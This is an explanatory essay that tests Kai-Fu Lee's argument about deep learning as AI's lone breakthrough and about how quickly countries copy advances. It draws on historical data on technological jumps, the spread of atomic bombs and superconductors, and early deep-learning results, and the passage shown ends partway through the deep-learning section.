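# Do machine-learning breakthroughs come in jumps, and how fast do other countries copy them?

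## Kai-Fu Lee's claim and how to test it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of its successes since about 2012 rely on one family of methods, deep learning. In 2018 and 2019 Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist turned investor, argued that deep learning was AI's only real breakthrough so far and that its methods were by then common knowledge. He concluded that the advantage would pass from the United States, which had the best researchers, to whichever country applied the methods fastest, probably China. His argument depends on two more general questions that measurements can answer at least roughly: whether a technology advances in sudden jumps or small steps, and how long other countries take to match a leader after an advance.

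Lee comes from Taiwan and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2018), reviewing his book *AI Superpowers*, called him an accomplished AI scientist and one of China's top venture capitalists. He worked at Apple, set up Microsoft's research laboratory in China in 1998, ran Google China until September 2009 and then founded Sinovation Ventures, a fund that invests almost entirely in Chinese companies, many of them in AI. He has first-hand knowledge of both countries, but he also had a financial interest in China's success.

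### The argument of 2018

A neural network is a large mathematical formula arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (the pixels of a photograph, say), multiplies them by adjustable weights called parameters, adds up the products, puts the sums through a simple fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives the answer, for instance whose face is in the picture. The parameters start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training means running the network on an example, measuring how far its answer is from the right one, adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeating this millions of times. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run the network, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

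"Deep" refers to the number of layers in a network. In the Council on Foreign Relations conversation *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee recalled that networks had one or two layers when he was a student, while newer ones had thousands. With that many layers, engineers no longer had to decide in advance which facts about a case mattered. He gave the example of a lending app whose network found that the charge left in an applicant's phone battery correlated slightly with repayment, which no loan officer would have thought to check.

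At a public event on 9 October 2018, Lee said the machines making headlines for diagnosing cancer or winning at Go were "mere applications" of one breakthrough, Quartz reported. In *The Four Waves of A.I* (2018), an essay he adapted from the book, he counted one true breakthrough in 60 years and compared deep learning with electricity, a single discovery that people then spent decades applying to lighting, cooking and trains.

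Sources date that discovery anywhere from 2008 to 2012. Quartz, in its own words, gave 2012, the year a Toronto team's neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Lee said "ten years ago" at the Council on Foreign Relations, evidently also in 2018. Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* (Snyder, 2019), an account of a talk Lee gave at the university, puts it "nine years ago", in the journalist's words. Stanford AI Lab's *AI Salon Event Archive* dates the talk to 7 December 2018, and the article appeared on 6 January 2019, so nine years back is 2009 or 2010. This spread is enough to make any estimate of how quickly China caught up unreliable. The 2012 date is the safest to use because it is the date of a scored result in a public contest.

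In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, Lee said that AI had moved from an era of discovery, in which the discoverer has a huge edge, to an era of implementation, because "the algorithms for AI are pretty well known to many practitioners." According to Stanford AI Lab's account of the December talk, he reasoned that close to a decade of research had produced a mass of free papers and open-source code, and that researchers were still publishing new ideas openly. Lee also told the UN's intellectual property agency, in WIPO's *From Discovery to Implementation*, that the originators of deep learning had never patented it, so patents did not stand in the way either.

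Lee argued that if everyone has the method, speed, execution, capital and data decide who wins, and that China had the edge in each. He told the Stanford audience that China had drawn 48 percent of the venture money going into AI in the previous year, against 38 percent for the United States. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he granted that America had ten times as many "super experts", but he thought China had more engineers at the level below and far more at the level below that, and said most applications needed only those engineers. He estimated that China had three to four times as many users as the United States, and that each produced three to four times as much data through phone payments, bicycle rentals and takeaway orders, or about ten times as much in all.

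The data figure is the least reliable of these. It is the product of two guesses, and Lee conceded to IEEE Spectrum that Google probably had more users than Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, though he thought Tencent's data were richer per person. The figure also describes clicks and purchases, which improve advertising or lending systems, whereas large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mainly from written text.

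Lee's 2018 forecast of a Chinese lead in AI was mostly about commercial products rather than research, a distinction the headlines didn't quite capture. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that China was already ahead in building products and making money from AI, "although the technology side is still substantially behind." A country can, for example, sell more face-recognition cameras than any other while its laboratories trail.

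### What he allowed for, and what he counted later

Lee was more cautious about his main premise, that no "deep learning 2.0" was on its way, than his slogans suggest. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that it "may very well be wrong", and that if a second breakthrough did arrive, the United States would probably be in the lead again. He thought one was possible within ten years but would not say how likely, with only one discovery in 62 years on which to base an estimate.

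Lee did give WIPO odds on three possible sources of the next big breakthrough: a combination of brain science and AI, quantum computing or other new hardware, and semantics or language understanding. He gave each a 5 to 20 percent chance of making a big difference. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one does so is between about 14 and 49 percent. That leaves much more room for another breakthrough than the claim that "there will be no other". He set no deadline, so the odds are hard to score.

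By December 2025 his count had changed. In a talk for a Stanford seminar, *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025), Lee named three big things that had made his old dream a reality: deep learning "around 2012 or so", then the transformer, then ChatGPT and the generative AI that followed it. The transformer is a neural-network design that lets a model weigh every word of a passage against every other, and nearly all large language models use it. OpenAI built the chatbot ChatGPT on such a model and released it in late 2022.

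Researchers published the transformer in 2017. In the autumn of 2018, Lee still told audiences to expect no second discovery for years, though he would later count the transformer as that discovery. It came from language, a field he listed for WIPO as a long shot. Others missed it too. So "nothing has happened since" is weak evidence at any given moment, because a method can be public for some time before anyone can tell how much it matters. Even the transformer's admirers underrated it. According to the published summary of *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), a podcast interview, Lee was surprised by the progress of larger transformers and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and he advised doctoral students either to find a company with enough compute or to invent whatever comes next.

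Someone defending Lee's 2018 claim could argue that the transformer doesn't belong on the list, because it is itself a deep neural network, trained in the way described above, and so is one more application of the single discovery. By the same reasoning, though, deep learning is only an application of the neural networks of the 1980s. The word "breakthrough" can also be used more broadly. In the podcast, Lee described the speech-recognition system he built as a student, which relied on an older statistical technique. He recalled that people had viewed it as "a big breakthrough at the time", but he doesn't include it in his tally of one breakthrough in 60 years.

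It helps to define a breakthrough more strictly, as a new method that makes possible results that earlier methods were not reaching. Whether the transformer qualifies then depends on whether other kinds of network were approaching the same results, not on which earlier work it built on.

### Three claims in one

Lee's argument runs together three claims, and they can come out differently:

- No breakthrough followed deep learning.
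- Once a method is known, other countries copy it quickly.
- A new breakthrough would give the lead back to the country that made it.

Copying here means building an equally capable system by any method. It differs from adoption, the spread of a technology into everyday use, which Lee thought could take ten or twenty years or more.

Lee's conclusion depends much more on his claim about copying than on the number of breakthroughs. If new methods appeared every five years but followers reproduced each one within months, the discoverer's lead would never last, and execution would still decide most of what happened between breakthroughs. If nothing new appeared for decades but the known methods were so expensive or difficult that few could use them well, the old leader would stay ahead without discovering anything.

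The claim that a breakthrough restores the lead is similarly incomplete, because in 2018 Lee didn't say how long the restored lead would last. In 2025 he partly answered this, saying that American companies would make most of the breakthroughs but nearly everyone would catch up within six to twelve months. If that is right, a breakthrough does restore the lead, but only briefly.

His reasons for expecting fast copying have shifted too. In 2018 he told IEEE Spectrum that governments had been able to hold back the spread of nuclear weapons because the technology was secret and took a huge amount of capital. He said AI was the opposite, because the algorithms were public and college students were founding companies on them. Seven years later he described American companies that kept their models closed so that nobody could copy them and were prepared to spend a trillion dollars on compute. Secrecy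 and the need for huge amounts of capital now applied, to some degree, to the most advanced AI. He still expected fast copying because he thought rivals would work out the principles, find another route or "just distill the models", meaning train their own models on the outputs of the leader's. This is a considerably bolder claim than his 2018 one, which relied mostly on AI being open.

"Leapfrogging" adds confusion to this debate because it can mean two things. A new method can overtake older ones, as deep learning overtook hand-written rules for recognising images, or a follower country can overtake the leading country. Lee forecast that China would overtake the leading country using the same algorithms. His caveat about a "deep learning 2.0" described the reverse case, in which a new method overtakes the old ones and the leading country keeps or regains its lead.

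### Measuring a jump in years

Showing that progress jumped requires a measure, a past trend on that measure, and a result far above the trend. In machine learning, the measure is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that everyone attempts under the same rules, which makes scores comparable across systems and over time.

Lee's student project shows how a benchmark works. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding several universities to build a system that could recognise continuous speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. The recordings came from roughly a hundred people, and the test speakers had to be different from those in the training data, so a system could not score well just by memorising voices. The established teams used hand-built rules and had raised accuracy from 10 or 20 percent of words to perhaps 50 or 60 percent.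 Lee applied a statistical method to the same task, using about 20 workstations' worth of spare compute. His first version got 70 or 80 percent of words right, and after several improvements it reached 96 percent.

That may have been a jump, but the percentages alone are not enough to tell, because Lee gave no dates for the earlier scores. He was about two years ahead of the other teams if they had been gaining 20 points a year, but closer to twenty years ahead if they had been gaining two.

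This is why the size of a jump is best stated in years early, meaning how many years sooner a result came than the past trend implied. For a trend that rises in a straight line, this is the new value minus the value the trend predicted for that date, divided by the yearly gain. If a measure has steadily gained 2 units a year and then gains 200 at once, the result came 100 years early, because the gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Many technologies grow by a constant percentage instead, so their jumps are easier to count in doublings. If a measure has doubled every two years and suddenly rises 32-fold, it has made five doublings at once, which puts it ten years early.

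The faster a field is moving, the fewer years the same gain is worth. Against a trend of 100 units a year, for example, those 200 units come only two years early. A large advance in a fast-moving field may therefore amount to very few years.

Whether a result counts as a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. In *AI Superpowers*, Lee described AI as making slow but steady progress for decades until progress rapidly accelerated. Almost any result from the fast years looks far ahead of a trend fitted to the slow decades, but the same result may be right on schedule for a trend fitted to the fast years. Anyone who reports a jump should say which trend they used and how many data points it had.

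A breakthrough also doesn't have to cause a jump, because a new method can start out no better than the old one and pull ahead gradually. And somebody can produce a jump without any breakthrough by spending fifty times the usual sum on a familiar method.

### Measuring a lag

A lag is the time between a leader's result and the first equal result by a given follower. Both endpoints are ambiguous because each result has at least three dates: the day the system worked inside the laboratory, the day the developer announced it, and the day outsiders could use it.

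Suppose the leader finishes a model in January, announces it in April and releases it in July. The follower finishes an equal one in October, announces it in November and releases it in December. The lag is nine months between completions, seven between announcements and five between releases. Comparing different kinds of dates widens the range. The lag is eleven months from the leader's completion to the follower's release, but only three from the leader's release to the follower's completion. A commentator can therefore make the gap look large or small by choosing which dates to compare, without saying anything false.

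A comparison should therefore use the same kind of date for both sides, and which kind depends on the question. Completion dates show how far ahead the leader was, but companies seldom disclose them. Rivals learn from an announcement that something can be done, and often roughly how, so the announcement date is a sensible starting point for measuring how long copying took. The release date matters when the follower needed to study the product or train on its outputs. For most AI models, release dates are the only dates outsiders have for both sides, and they understate the lead of a developer that holds back a finished model for safety testing.

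The test also needs a definition of "equal." A follower may match the leader on one benchmark, perhaps one it prepared for, and trail on everything else. If nobody has matched a result yet, we know only that the lag is at least the time since that result appeared.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Lee said in 2025 that Chinese researchers were as excited by the transformer as the Americans were, but that the large companies would not pay for the thousand or more specialised chips (GPUs) that serious work required, because nobody could see a profit in it. By his account, China began to catch up on the day ChatGPT came out. Counting from the 2017 transformer paper therefore gives a lag about five years longer than counting from ChatGPT. The longer figure includes years when the companies had access to the method but chose not to spend the money, so it doesn't measure only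 their ability to copy it.

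## The atomic bomb, superconductors and other older technologies

From 2015 to 2019, AI Impacts, a research group that searches the history of technology for clues about AI, looked for past jumps and measured how many years early each one came. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. The researchers counted a new result as a jump if it came at least ten years ahead of the trend.

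They found 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends, and 39 of the jumps were at least a century ahead of the earlier trend. Many of these deserve little weight. The figures for books produced in Western Europe, for example, have one data point every fifty or hundred years, and a point in such a series can easily be a century off the trend by chance. So a researcher also judged, case by case, whether the earlier trend was steady enough for the new result to stand out clearly. Only 20 jumps met this standard, and 14 of those were at least a century early. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, because one event can affect several trends. The 14 jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent.

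| Event | Measure | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
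| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

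On average, large, clear jumps accounted for about 14 percent of a trend's total progress. Among trends with at least one such jump, the share was 38 percent, so most of their progress still came from smaller steps or from jumps too unclear to count.

The 32 percent is roughly an upper limit on how common such jumps are, because the researchers searched for them deliberately. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a reward for good ones, and searched Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise, as AI Impacts explained in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They chose the technologies from about ninety suggestions, and then chose the measures, partly because these looked likely to contain a jump.

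The team may also have missed some jumps, because it studied some trends for only a short stretch of their history and could not judge jumps in periods with poor records. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) wrote that she had come to think jumps were more common than she once believed, partly because the team kept finding them where it wasn't especially looking. She expected some errors in the data, but said she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

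### Ship size and the choice of trend line

Every figure in the table depends on a trend line. By default, AI Impacts assumed either equal gains each year (a straight line) or equal percentage growth (an exponential curve). *Historic trends in ship size* applies this method to the largest Royal Navy battleships of 1637 to 1876 and reports eleven jumps in tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and six in displacement (the weight of the ship). The largest jump, 77 years of progress in tonnage, came with HMS *Warrior* of 1860, one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls.

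A hyperbola fits the same ships well. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising until the curve turns vertical at a fixed date. Plotted over time, 1 divided by the cube of each record tonnage falls in a nearly straight line that reaches zero in about 1869. None of the battleships was more than ten years ahead of this curve. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship with about six times the volume of any other afloat, drops from 416 years ahead to 11.

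Neither curve settles whether battleship size jumped. The hyperbola fits the past well, but it implies infinitely large ships by 1869, so it was bound to fail soon. It also limits the size of any jump, because a ship built in 1858 could be at most 11 years ahead of it. Still, if a plausible change of curve removes all the battleship jumps, they are weak evidence that shipbuilding advanced in jumps.

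The *Great Eastern* is a stronger case. Other ships took 41 years to match its length, according to Nuño Sempere's separate study in *Discontinuous Progress*. Its owners gained little from this lead. They never filled the ship's holds, and after years of losses they sold it to a company that used it to lay the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

### Which measures jumped

AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measured. Sixteen tracked a product feature that is desirable but isn't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a tower. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the small and unclear ones, against 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six of those 22 tracked something close to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and averaged 0.3.

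Several famous inventions barely show up as jumps in the data. American syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use, and an effective but unpleasant treatment already existed. Particle accelerator energy and communication cable capacity grew smoothly. Chess program ratings rose so regularly that a 2008 rating four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, also fell short of the ten-year threshold.

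One explanation, suggested in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explposives?*, is that people search hard for improvements on the measures they care about most and usually find plenty of small ones. Measures that few people are trying to improve have more room for a sudden change. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, sent its shells about 25 miles up, when the previous known record was around one mile. It was inaccurate and wore out its barrels quickly, but the army wanted it to frighten Parisians. Grace thought such a gun might have been possible for some time before anyone had a reason to build it.

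Thresholds can also turn steady progress into a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. Aeroplanes then got faster every few years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone plotting the range and speed of aircraft could have predicted this. A benchmark that gives no credit for partly solved problems can produce the same effect in machine learning.

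The list of ten also shows that jumps do not always involve breakthroughs. The telegraph, the aeroplane, the missile and the bomb each used a method that was new for the measure on which it jumped. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were mostly much larger versions of familiar machines, although the ship had an innovative hull.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a jump. Land-speed records rose by 1.8 miles an hour per year before jet-powered cars and by 164 afterwards. Grace warned that this pattern was a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, it could make it harder for followers to catch up, because the leader may have moved on by the time they match the new result.

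### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Estimating how common jumps are requires a list of technologies that was not compiled with jumps in mind. Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's collection of technology histories, which ranges from aviation to roller coasters. Relying mostly on the Wikipedia entries, he judged that 19 had probably had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the possible jumps big, which is 24 percent of the list. He guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large, clear jump, and so arrived at 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

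This sample is fairer, but the judgements are much less certain, since Sempere usually had no data series to measure against. One of his 12 was the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in modern computer chips, invented in 1959. Yet the number of calculations a dollar could buy grew at nearly the same rate before and after that date. Early MOSFETs were also slower and less reliable than the transistors they later replaced. Another of the 12 was petroleum, whose use began to rise steeply around 1850. But use of almost any product rises steeply when it replaces an older one, even if buyers get only slightly more for their money.

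AI Impacts had measured eight of the 50 technologies, which allows a rough check on Sempere's judgements. Sempere had classed seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, and the measurements confirmed three. Eight cases are very few, but they suggest that judging from Wikipedia leads people to see more jumps than measurements support.

Another objection is that broad subjects such as robotics contain many technologies, so they have more chances to include a jump. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24 percent of his broad subjects and the same share of his narrow ones. Timing is a harder problem, because a 24 percent chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history implies a much smaller chance in any particular decade.

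Critics also object that a technology's growth can look smooth to specialists reconstructing it from archives and still come as a shock to the people on the receiving end. Japan had seen little of the gradual growth of Western warships, so the arrival of American steamships in the 1850s seemed abrupt there. This is a fair objection to taking reassurance from smooth curves, but it is more about lags than jumps, because the shock depends on how closely a country was following the technology.

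It seems reasonable to guess that one technology in ten ever has a large, clear jump, but nobody has good enough data to support a precise figure.

### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the largest jump on AI Impacts' list. Explosives are usually rated by how many kilograms of TNT would match the blast from one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised this ratio from around 0.5 to around 2. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. AI Impacts calculated in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* that this was about 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend and more than 3,000 years ahead of a linear one. The jump is large on either curve, unlike the battleship jumps, which can disappear when a different curve is used.

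The atomic bomb was not clearly cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power. The pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million, or $335 million in 2014 dollars. The bomb was as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT, so by his figure it cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton, at 1920 prices converted to 2014 dollars. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, over the nine bombs it had produced by 1946 raises the bomb's cost to about $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent.

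AI Impacts rightly called this evidence weak. The figure for an extra bomb relies on an anecdote, and the price of TNT leaves out the casing, fuse and other parts of a conventional bomb. Cost per ton also misses much of what made the weapon important, because one aircraft could now do what would otherwise have taken about two thousand. But the comparison still shows that an invention can be thousands of years ahead of trend on one measure and unremarkable on another.

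Physics accounts for most of the jump. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the electrons of atoms, while a nuclear weapon splits the nucleus, which holds vastly more energy. Bomb-makers had little in between to improve step by step. Timing also mattered. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, by AI Impacts, notes that the United States tried to build a bomb almost as soon as it realised one was feasible. Outsiders therefore had no decades of small, unprofitable attempts to watch.

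The other countries took between four and nineteen years to match the first test:

| Country | Decision to build | First test | Years from decision to test | Years after the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1941 | July 1945 | 3.8 | |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5.1 | 14.6 |
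| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9.8 | 19.3 |

The decision dates are approximate, because the Soviet Union had run a small programme since 1943 and France committed itself in stages. France tested its bomb more than ten years after the Soviet Union, but took only about a year longer to get from decision to test. Much of the lag passed before a government had decided to try. Similarly, Lee said that Chinese companies would not pay for large transformers before ChatGPT.

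Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet designers copied it closely for their first test in 1949. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could still have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without such intelligence, which implies that espionage saved it two or three years.

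Some of the most useful information was public anyway. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work. Days later the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project that named the main ways of making the explosive material. From it, other countries could learn which methods were worth funding.

The hardest part of building a bomb was producing the nuclear material. A bomb needs either plutonium, which must be made in a nuclear reactor and extracted chemically, or uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium and is hard to separate because it is almost identical to the rest. About 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget went toward building factories and producing these materials. Soviet scientists had stolen designs but were short of uranium until they found a large stock in occupied Germany, and their first plutonium-producing reactor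 started only in June 1948. Britain had its first piece of plutonium in the spring of 1952 and tested a bomb that October. China produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964 and tested a bomb nine months later.

Britain is the best evidence that knowledge was not the main obstacle. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew the design, yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union. The United States had cut off cooperation in 1946, and Britain, which was short of money, made its decision later than the Soviet Union and built on a smaller scale. China also lost an ally's help. The Soviet Union supplied training and equipment in the 1950s, then refused to hand over a promised sample bomb in 1959 and withdrew its advisers in 1960. China still built a bomb, at enormous cost for a poor country.

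Lee (2018) attributes the slow spread of nuclear weapons to secrecy and the huge amount of capital they required. This explanation is about half right. Secrecy delayed a determined rival by a few years at most. The need for capital, industrial plant and political will slowed the spread more, and later followers also faced diplomatic pressure not to try.

A country that was slow to copy one weapon was not always slow to copy the next. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so in November 1955. China tested its own in June 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb and more than a year before France tested a hydrogen bomb.

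### A superconductor that laboratories could bake

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the effect in 1911, in mercury at 4.2 kelvin, about 269 degrees below zero Celsius. Over the next 75 years they raised the record temperature to somewhat less than 30 kelvin, and many thought the leading theory ruled out much higher temperatures.

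In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found superconductivity at around that limit in an unlikely material, a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* credits this ceramic with 35 kelvin, which put it 26 years ahead of the previous trend. The larger jump came the next year, when researchers replaced the lanthanum with yttrium. The new compound, YBa2Cu3O7, worked at 93 kelvin. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, the extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. It took one, so the compound came about 140 years early.

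The jump looks much smaller against the later rate of progress, which AI Impacts put at 5.7 kelvin a year. At that rate, the same gain would have come only about nine years early. The biggest jump was also a separate event from the breakthrough. The Zurich team opened up a new class of materials, and less than a year later researchers in another country held the record.

Those researchers were Paul Chu's group at the University of Houston and Maw-Kuen Wu's at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Wu's team saw the effect on 29 January 1987. Chu announced the temperature on 16 February but held back the formula until his paper came out on 2 March. The manuscript he had sent to the journal had ytterbium, a different element, in place of yttrium throughout. Chu blamed a typing error, though many of his rivals suspected he had done it deliberately to mislead them.

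It made little difference. On 24 February Zhao Zhongxian's group at the Institute of Physics in Beijing announced superconductivity at about the same temperature and named the elements, including yttrium. The lag was eight days between announcements and about three weeks between laboratory results. A group in Tokyo also had the material by the end of February. On 18 March dozens of teams presented results on the new superconductors at a packed session in a New York hotel that ran until the early hours.

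Zhao's group in Beijing got its result before Chu had published the recipe, so it was not copying in the everyday sense. The group had been working on the Zurich ceramics since autumn 1986, and replacing lanthanum with a chemically similar element was an obvious thing to try. Both teams started from the Zurich paper of September 1986. Houston and Huntsville needed a little over four months from then, and Beijing about five.

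This speed was possible because the recipe is simple. A chemist grinds together powders of yttrium oxide, barium carbonate and copper oxide, bakes the mixture at roughly 900 degrees Celsius, grinds it again, presses it into a pellet and heats it in oxygen. Ordinary suppliers sell the ingredients, and the furnace is standard equipment. A failed batch loses the chemist only a day or two. Success is also easy to recognise. The material superconducts above 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, so a chemist can cool the pellet cheaply and check whether a magnet floats above it. Chu and Wu's first samples were impure mixtures of several compounds and still showed the effect, so other labs did not need a pure sample to reproduce it. School classes were making the material within months.

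A bomb programme gets no such feedback. It must spend years building factories before it can test a bomb, and a bomb with half the necessary plutonium produces no nuclear explosion, even if the rest of the design is correct.

Using the new superconductor was much harder than making it. It is a brittle ceramic, and companies needed well over a decade to turn it into long, flexible wire they could sell. A laboratory in Beijing could match the American result in weeks, but almost nobody in either country had a practical use for the material at that point.

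### How slowly technologies reach everyday use

Adoption usually takes far longer than either of these cases of copying. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. The technologies include steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars, personal computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

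Records rarely show when a technology first arrived in a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from later use. After a country adopts the telephone, for example, the number of telephones climbs steeply and then gradually levels off. They could therefore estimate when the climb began from the shape of the curve in the years with good records. These estimates depend on their economic model and can be badly wrong for any single country.

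Lags were also much shorter for newer technologies, falling from more than a century for steam and motor ships to under ten years for the internet. On average, a technology invented ten years later had a lag about 4.3 years shorter. This acceleration began long before computers. It may be somewhat overstated, because the slowest adopters of recent inventions may not yet have enough data to be included in the average.

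The 45-year average lag is a poor guide to how quickly China could equal an American laboratory. Comin and Hobijn measured each lag from the date of invention, wherever it happened, so even the inventing country can have one, and their average includes many poor countries that were never trying to match the leader. The figure is a better base rate for the wider spread of AI through the world's economies. Lee's estimate that AI will take ten or twenty years or more to spread into everyday use looks fast by comparison, although it is slower than the spread of the internet.

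## Deep learning, 2009 to 2015

The breakthrough Lee based his argument on combined old ideas with new hardware and data. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a procedure for calculating how to change each parameter of a network to reduce the network's error. It begins with the last layer, where the effect of each parameter on the answer is easy to calculate. It then works back to the first layer, using each layer's results to calculate the effects in the layer before it, so a single backward pass gives a correction for every parameter.

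In 1989 Yann LeCun used backpropagation to train a convolutional network, a design that suits images. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across the picture, computing the same sum at each position, so a grid that detects a vertical edge can find one anywhere. This takes far fewer parameters than an ordinary layer, which has separate weights for every pixel. By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques, according to the Understanding AI newsletter's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But the networks did badly on larger and more varied images, and most researchers moved on to other methods.

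Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton wrote in 2017 that the main problem had been scale, because deep networks had needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation than anyone had in the 1980s. This was in a new prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), their paper on the network now known as AlexNet.

Powerful chips and a large set of labeled images became available at about the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers designed for video games, do many simple calculations at once. In 2006 the chipmaker Nvidia announced CUDA, software that made these chips much easier to use for other work. In 2009 a team led by Fei-Fei Li published ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labeled photographs. Li had calculated that student helpers would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures, but she finished in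 two by paying workers through an Amazon website.

AlexNet also used a few training techniques that were new or recent. Older networks passed each sum through a function that flattens out at both ends, which makes the corrections tiny and learning slow. AlexNet used a simpler function that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and networks that used it learned several times faster. A second technique, dropout, switches off a random half of the units in some layers for each training example, so the network can't depend on particular combinations of units that happen to fit the training pictures.

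AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters, compared with seven layers and 60,000 parameters in LeCun's 1998 network. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that deep learning took over because of large datasets and faster computing rather than any major intellectual advance. This seems mostly right, though it understates the importance of training techniques. In the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older activation functions.

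### Speech, digits and photographs

In 2009 Hinton's group at the University of Toronto used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton (2009) reported a modest first improvement in *Deep Belief Networks for Phone Recognition*. Their best network got 23.0 percent of speech sounds wrong on a standard set of recordings, compared with 24.4 percent for the best earlier system they listed.

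The large gain in speech recognition came in 2011. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft tested a deep network on recorded telephone conversations. It got 18.5 percent of words wrong, about a third fewer than the 27.4 percent for a system of the older statistical type trained on the same recordings. But a 2012 review by Hinton and colleagues from four research groups shows that an older system had already reached 18.6 percent with about 2,000 hours of training speech, compared with the network's 309. So the new method only matched what older methods could already achieve, but it needed less than a sixth of the data.

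Between these two speech results, a Swiss group showed that graphics chips could greatly improve the results of an old method. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained plain neural networks, without convolutional layers, on a benchmark of handwritten digits. A graphics card made the training about 40 times faster. Their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.35 percent, and the group suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than in algorithms. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), they reported cutting the error rate to 0.31 percent by combining several networks.

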